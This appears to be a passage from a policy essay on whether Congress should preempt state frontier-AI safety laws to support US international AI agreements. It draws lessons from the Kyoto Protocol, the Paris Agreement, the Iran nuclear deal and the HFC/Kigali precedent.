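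The argument for speaking with one voice is most convincing here. It applies equally to a promise that only national regulators will see the results of dangerous-capability tests, since one state could make them public. A president also needs to be able to offer concessions and withdraw them. If China agreed to restrict a type of model for as long as the United States did, the president would need the power to lift the American restriction when China lifted its own, but a state ban would stay in place until that state's legislature repealed it. The Supreme Court had a similar concern about Massachusetts's sanctions in *Crosby*.

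State legislators also have little reason to consider how their laws affect US commitments abroad. They answer to their own voters, who may never have heard of the agreement, and they do not have to explain a breach to Beijing or Brussels. Texas bore little of the diplomatic damage when it executed Medellín. And while federal lawyers keep threatening to sue states over their AI laws, a foreign official cannot be sure which of those laws will still exist next year, an uncertainty that a clear federal statute would remove.

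The main reply is that state laws are the only binding rules on frontier safety that the United States can cite. To show that developers must publish safety frameworks or report a loss of control, an American diplomat has to point to California's law and, starting in January, to those of New York and Illinois. If Congress preempted these laws without replacing them, the president alone would speak for the country but would have less to offer. The White House's March recommendations would have much the same effect. Uniformity also would not stop the president from changing position, as Trump did between September and November.

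The reply has limits. California did not pass SB 53 as a promise to anyone abroad, and it can repeal the law without consulting another government. Most of what the state laws require is also procedural. And the reply works only against preemption that sets no federal standard. Preemption that came with an enforceable federal limit would impose binding requirements of its own, probably more than the states do now.

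Both arguments allow Congress to preempt only some of the state laws. Most promises another government would want from the United States on catastrophic risk set minimum requirements, and a state that demands more of its developers does not break them. For an agreement that needs uniform rules, such as one on audits or secret test results, Congress could preempt only the state rules that conflict with it.

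## What earlier US commitments on climate and Iran show

The United States has made promises about climate change in several legal forms, and it made a promise to Iran in the weakest of those forms. Some never took effect and some lasted only until a new president dropped them, but one, on refrigerant gases, is still in force. The cause of each failure could have been the states, a change of president, or the rule that a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

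| Commitment | Form | Vote in Congress | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Treaty | Senate consented in 1992 | US exit takes effect in February 2027 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Treaty, signed but not ratified | Senate objected in advance, 95–0 | US never joined |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | None | US left for the second time in January 2026 |
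| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | 58 senators backed a move to reject it, but needed 60 | US left in May 2018 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Treaty, ratified after Congress passed a statute | Senate consented in 2022, 69–27 | In force |

### Kyoto and the Senate

On July 25, 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution setting conditions on any such agreement (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). Biniaz's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* explains that the senators opposed binding emissions limits for developed countries unless developing countries accepted binding commitments in the same period. Kyoto set no such limits for China or India.

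The resolution had no legal force, and President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 anyway. The protocol would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below 1990 levels. Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The Senate's 95–0 vote suggests that the Kyoto Protocol could not have won even a simple majority, let alone the two-thirds it needed. The change of president probably made little difference, since Clinton had two years to submit the protocol and did not. Other governments had warning of the Senate's opposition, because the vote took place more than four months before they adopted the text.

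### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target and does not make it legally binding. This helped President Barack Obama avoid a Senate vote. On the last day of the talks, in December 2015, American lawyers found the word "shall" where they had expected "should" in a clause on developed countries' targets. A binding target might have required the Senate's consent, so the French hosts changed the word before delegates adopted the text.

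President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 and pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until November 4, 2020. Joe Biden rejoined on February 19, 2021, and pledged a cut of 50–52% by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Trump gave notice again on January 27, 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

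Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House. No state caused them, and the Senate did not vote on them. The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties contributed indirectly, because it gave Obama a reason to choose a form of agreement that his successor could easily abandon.

A treaty would not necessarily have lasted longer. The Senate consented to the UN climate convention, the treaty underlying the Paris Agreement, in 1992. Trump gave notice of leaving the convention too, on February 27, 2026, and the exit takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

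Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough for the US to rejoin. If it is not, a future president would need 67 Senate votes to reverse a withdrawal that one president made alone.

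### What the states delivered after the federal government left

On the day Trump announced the first Paris exit, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the United States Climate Alliance to keep pursuing the national target. The alliance grew to about two dozen governors, whose states have more than half the country's population. California also kept its carbon market linked to Quebec's, even though the federal government sued over the link.

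In 2018 a coalition led by California's governor, Jerry Brown, and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg estimated that, without federal help, existing state, city and business policies and market trends would cut national emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2025. This was about two thirds of the cut needed to meet the lower end of Obama's pledge. Much wider local action could bring the cut to 24%. A year later the coalition estimated that ambitious local action could bring it to 37% by 2030, nearly three quarters of what Biden later promised. The coalition was campaigning for such action, and its more ambitious scenarios are estimates of what was possible, not forecasts.

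National emissions were about 20% below their 2005 level in 2024, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, and rose again in 2025. The country missed Obama's target but achieved most of the planned reduction.

It is unclear how much of that the states caused. By the alliance's own count, its members' net emissions in 2022 were 19% below their 2005 level, compared with about 17% for the whole country. The small gap suggests that much of the decline would have happened without the alliance, as cheap gas and renewable energy replaced coal across the country. The comparison is rough, though, because some members started with fairly clean power grids and had less coal to replace.

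States also made the federal promise harder to keep. More than two dozen of them challenged Obama's main rule on power plant emissions, and the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, two months after the Paris talks ended. The power industry still met the rule's 2030 goal by 2019, mainly because coal had become uncompetitive.

State policy was also vulnerable where it depended on federal permission. California needs a federal waiver to set stricter car emissions standards than the national ones. In June 2025 Congress and Trump revoked the waiver for the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Unlike those standards, SB 53 does not require a federal waiver.

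### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enrich it to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, and accept close inspection. The State Department later told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it.

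While the talks were still going on, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter on March 9, 2015, that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister replied that doing so would violate international law, but a political commitment is not legally binding.

A law that passed the Senate 98–1 let Congress reject the Iran nuclear deal by joint resolution, which Obama could veto. On September 10, 2015, supporters of rejection won 58 votes to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 needed. Obama could therefore carry out the deal even though most senators opposed it.

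Trump withdrew the US from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored the sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding them in July 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021. Under the deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. In February 2023, a Pentagon official said it would need about 12 days.

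The withdrawal also made a new deal harder to negotiate. When Biden tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw. American officials replied that no president could give one. Iran's demand is unusually direct evidence that a broken promise can hurt American credibility, although the talks had other obstacles.

A new president ended the Iran nuclear deal, but the lack of support in Congress made that possible. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in 2015 that the administration had not sought a treaty because getting one through the Senate had become impossible. But 58 senators opposed the deal, so Obama could not have won approval by statute either, or by treaty even if treaties needed only a simple majority.

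States played a small part. Many had laws to keep their pension funds from investing in companies that did business in Iran, and Congress had expressly allowed such laws in 2010. In the deal, the United States promised only to "actively encourage" state officials to take account of the new policy. The State Department wrote to all 50 governors in 2016, and Greg Abbott of Texas refused to change his state's law. This might have become a serious dispute if the deal had survived, but federal sanctions affected Iran far more than state investment rules did.

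Iran had a reason to accept an American promise that it knew might not last. It received sanctions relief early and could resume enrichment if the United States left the nuclear deal, so it would lose less from a broken promise than if its own concessions had been permanent.

### How the refrigerant law survived

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners, and many trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began restricting some uses in 2015, but a federal appeals court struck down part of its rules in 2017. California then adopted the same bans under its own law, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) Prohibitions in California*. LaMotte and Schnur's *Washington State Passes Climate Bill to Restrict Certain Uses of HFCs* reports that Washington State followed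 in May 2019.

Manufacturers wanted a federal law. Stephen Yurek, who led their trade association, told senators that without one, companies might have to make two versions of the same equipment, one with HFCs and one without. The industry had already spent billions of dollars developing substitutes. Yurek also argued that import limits would protect American companies from foreign producers selling HFCs below cost (Yurek 2020, *Written Testimony of Stephen R. Yurek*).

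The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Senators Tom Carper and John Kennedy introduced in 2019, would have given the manufacturers what they wanted. But John Barrasso, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment committee, refused to advance it unless it stopped states from setting their own HFC limits. The White House agreed with him, while environmental groups and Democratic states opposed that condition just as firmly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Refrigerator makers in peril as Congress fights over coolants*.

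Yurek did not think preemption was necessary. He told the senators that the industry's main problem was the lack of a federal standard. State standards would soon stop mattering, he said, because once a company had switched to a substitute, "there is nothing left for a state to regulate."

In September 2020, the senators agreed on a compromise that barred states for five years from restricting HFCs in a short list of essential uses, including medical inhalers, semiconductor manufacturing and military fire suppression. The protection could be extended by up to five more years, according to AHRI's *Summary Barrasso-Carper-Kennedy Amendment* (2020). States kept their power over ordinary heating and cooling equipment, which disappointed a contractors' association, according to ACHR News' *Congress Approves HFC Phasedown Plan in Omnibus Bill*. On December 27, 2020, Trump signed the act, which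 cuts HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036.

The corresponding international agreement is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the treaty on the ozone layer. Some Republicans had asked Trump to send it to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Biden sent it, and the Senate consented on September 21, 2022, by 69 votes to 27, with five votes more than it needed. *Senate Ratifies Pact to Curb Broad Category of Potent Greenhouse Gases* (Friedman and Davenport, 2022) reports that the 21 Republicans in favor included their leader, Mitch McConnell.

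Passing a domestic law first helped the Kigali Amendment win ratification. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol before he had a law to carry it out, whereas the Senate considered Kigali after Congress had passed the AIM Act. The Act already required American companies to make the reduction that senators would be promising other countries. One senator gave the Act's earlier passage as a reason for supporting ratification, according to the Congressional Record.

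The AIM Act has since survived an attempt to loosen the rules under it. In May 2026 the EPA extended deadlines for supermarkets, cold storage and other users to switch refrigerants, according to its *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). Resnick's *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* reports that the agency expects the delays to add 68.1 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. That is about 1.5% of the 4.6 billion tons that the EPA had expected the act to save, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Phasing Down HFCs*. The percentage is only a rough comparison because the two estimates come from different analyses.

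The EPA could change those deadlines because Congress had left them to the agency, but it could not raise the overall limit on HFCs, which Congress wrote into the statute. Within the industry, both Yurek's old association and the refrigerant distributors objected to the change, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*. In July, 19 attorneys general sued, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington State Attorney General's Office pointed out that the new federal rule does not override the state's own HFC laws.

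Federalism strengthened the HFC commitment. State bans replaced some of the federal rules the court had struck down, and still apply where the EPA has weakened its requirements. They may also have pushed companies to support a federal law, although Yurek's testimony suggests that foreign competition and the need for certainty mattered more. Changes of president delayed ratification and loosened some deadlines but did not undo the main commitment. The treaty won the two-thirds Senate vote it needed because it had support in both parties.

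Putting a commitment in a statute does not guarantee that it will last. Biden's main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed the Senate 51–50 in 2022 without a Republican vote. In July 2025 Republicans ended many of its clean energy tax credits, also by a 51–50 Senate vote, in the package from which they had just removed the AI moratorium. The AIM Act, by contrast, had supporters in both parties and an industry that had invested in complying with it.

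### Do treaties last longer?

A few famous cases could give a misleading picture of American reliability. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long 7,966 US agreements lasted, using State Department lists from 1982 to 2012. About 5% were treaties and the rest were executive agreements, most of which Congress had authorized in some way.

Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15% chance of ending during those years if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. The difference remained after accounting for each agreement's subject, partner country and president. It also remained when Nyarko left out the shortest-lived tenth of agreements, in case presidents had made those alone.

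These results fit Martin's theory that a president who seeks the Senate's consent signals an intention to comply. If the theory is right, treaties should have the largest advantage over executive agreements when Senate support is hardest to get. Nyarko found that, at any given time, a treaty was about 73% less likely to end than an executive agreement if the president who made it had weak support in the Senate, and 69% less likely if support was strong. The difference is consistent with the theory but small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

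Koremenos (2019) notes in a reply that Nyarko uses an agreement's lifespan as a proxy for its durability, so the study does not show that 50% of executive agreements were broken promises. An agreement on a joint research project may end because the scientists have finished their work, while a treaty can stay on the list for decades after a government stops honoring it. Nyarko's "typical" agreement is also about defense, where only 1% of agreements were treaties, so the 15% figure relies heavily on patterns from other subjects.

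Putting an AI agreement into treaty form would not necessarily make it last. Presidents may use treaties mainly for promises that already have broad support and would have lasted anyway. The three cases are consistent with this, since most senators opposed Kyoto's terms and the Iran deal, and both failed, while Kigali had broad support and held.

Nyarko's data also exclude political commitments, so they don't show how long such commitments last. Every agreement the United States has made with China on AI takes this form. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, find that such agreements increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements.

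### Where AI differs

State laws are a stronger backup for US commitments on AI than they were for the Paris Agreement. About two dozen states could not control emissions in Texas or Florida, but a few companies train most American frontier models, and several of the largest are based in California. One state can therefore regulate much of what an international agreement on frontier AI would cover. This backup is also easier to lose, because a court ruling against SB 53 would remove a much larger share of US AI regulation than a ruling against one state's climate law would remove of US climate policy.

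Other governments would find it much harder to detect an American breach of an AI agreement. Officials can estimate carbon emissions from fuel use and count HFCs as companies make or import them. The EPA has collected reports on HFC production and imports since 2022 and publishes them, according to its *Analysis of 2022-2025 HFC Allocation Program Data* (2026). Inspectors in Iran could measure uranium. No comparable measurement exists for catastrophic AI risk, and a company can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it, so China might never find out that an American developer had exceeded an agreed risk limit.

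Breaking an AI safety commitment could also do more damage before other countries could respond than breaking a climate or nuclear one. Leaving the Paris Agreement takes a year, and a country that misses an emissions target can make deeper cuts later. Iran could start enriching again when the United States left. A government that had held back its own AI developers might not recover the lost time so easily. If a released model had helped to start a pandemic, no later correction would undo it.

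The HFC law also had the advantage that many manufacturers stood to profit from its restrictions, because they had substitutes to sell. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. They might well support reporting and audit rules, which cost them little, but they have much less reason to support a limit that would stop them from releasing their best product.

Yurek's argument against preemption does not apply to AI either. He argued that a refrigerator maker switches gases once and then has little reason to care about state HFC rules, whereas fuel economy standards make carmakers redesign their vehicles whenever the rules change. Frontier AI is more like cars, because developers release new models every few months and each one can raise new risks. States would still have something to regulate after a federal AI law passed, so Congress could not expect the dispute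 over preemption to fade as it did for refrigerants.
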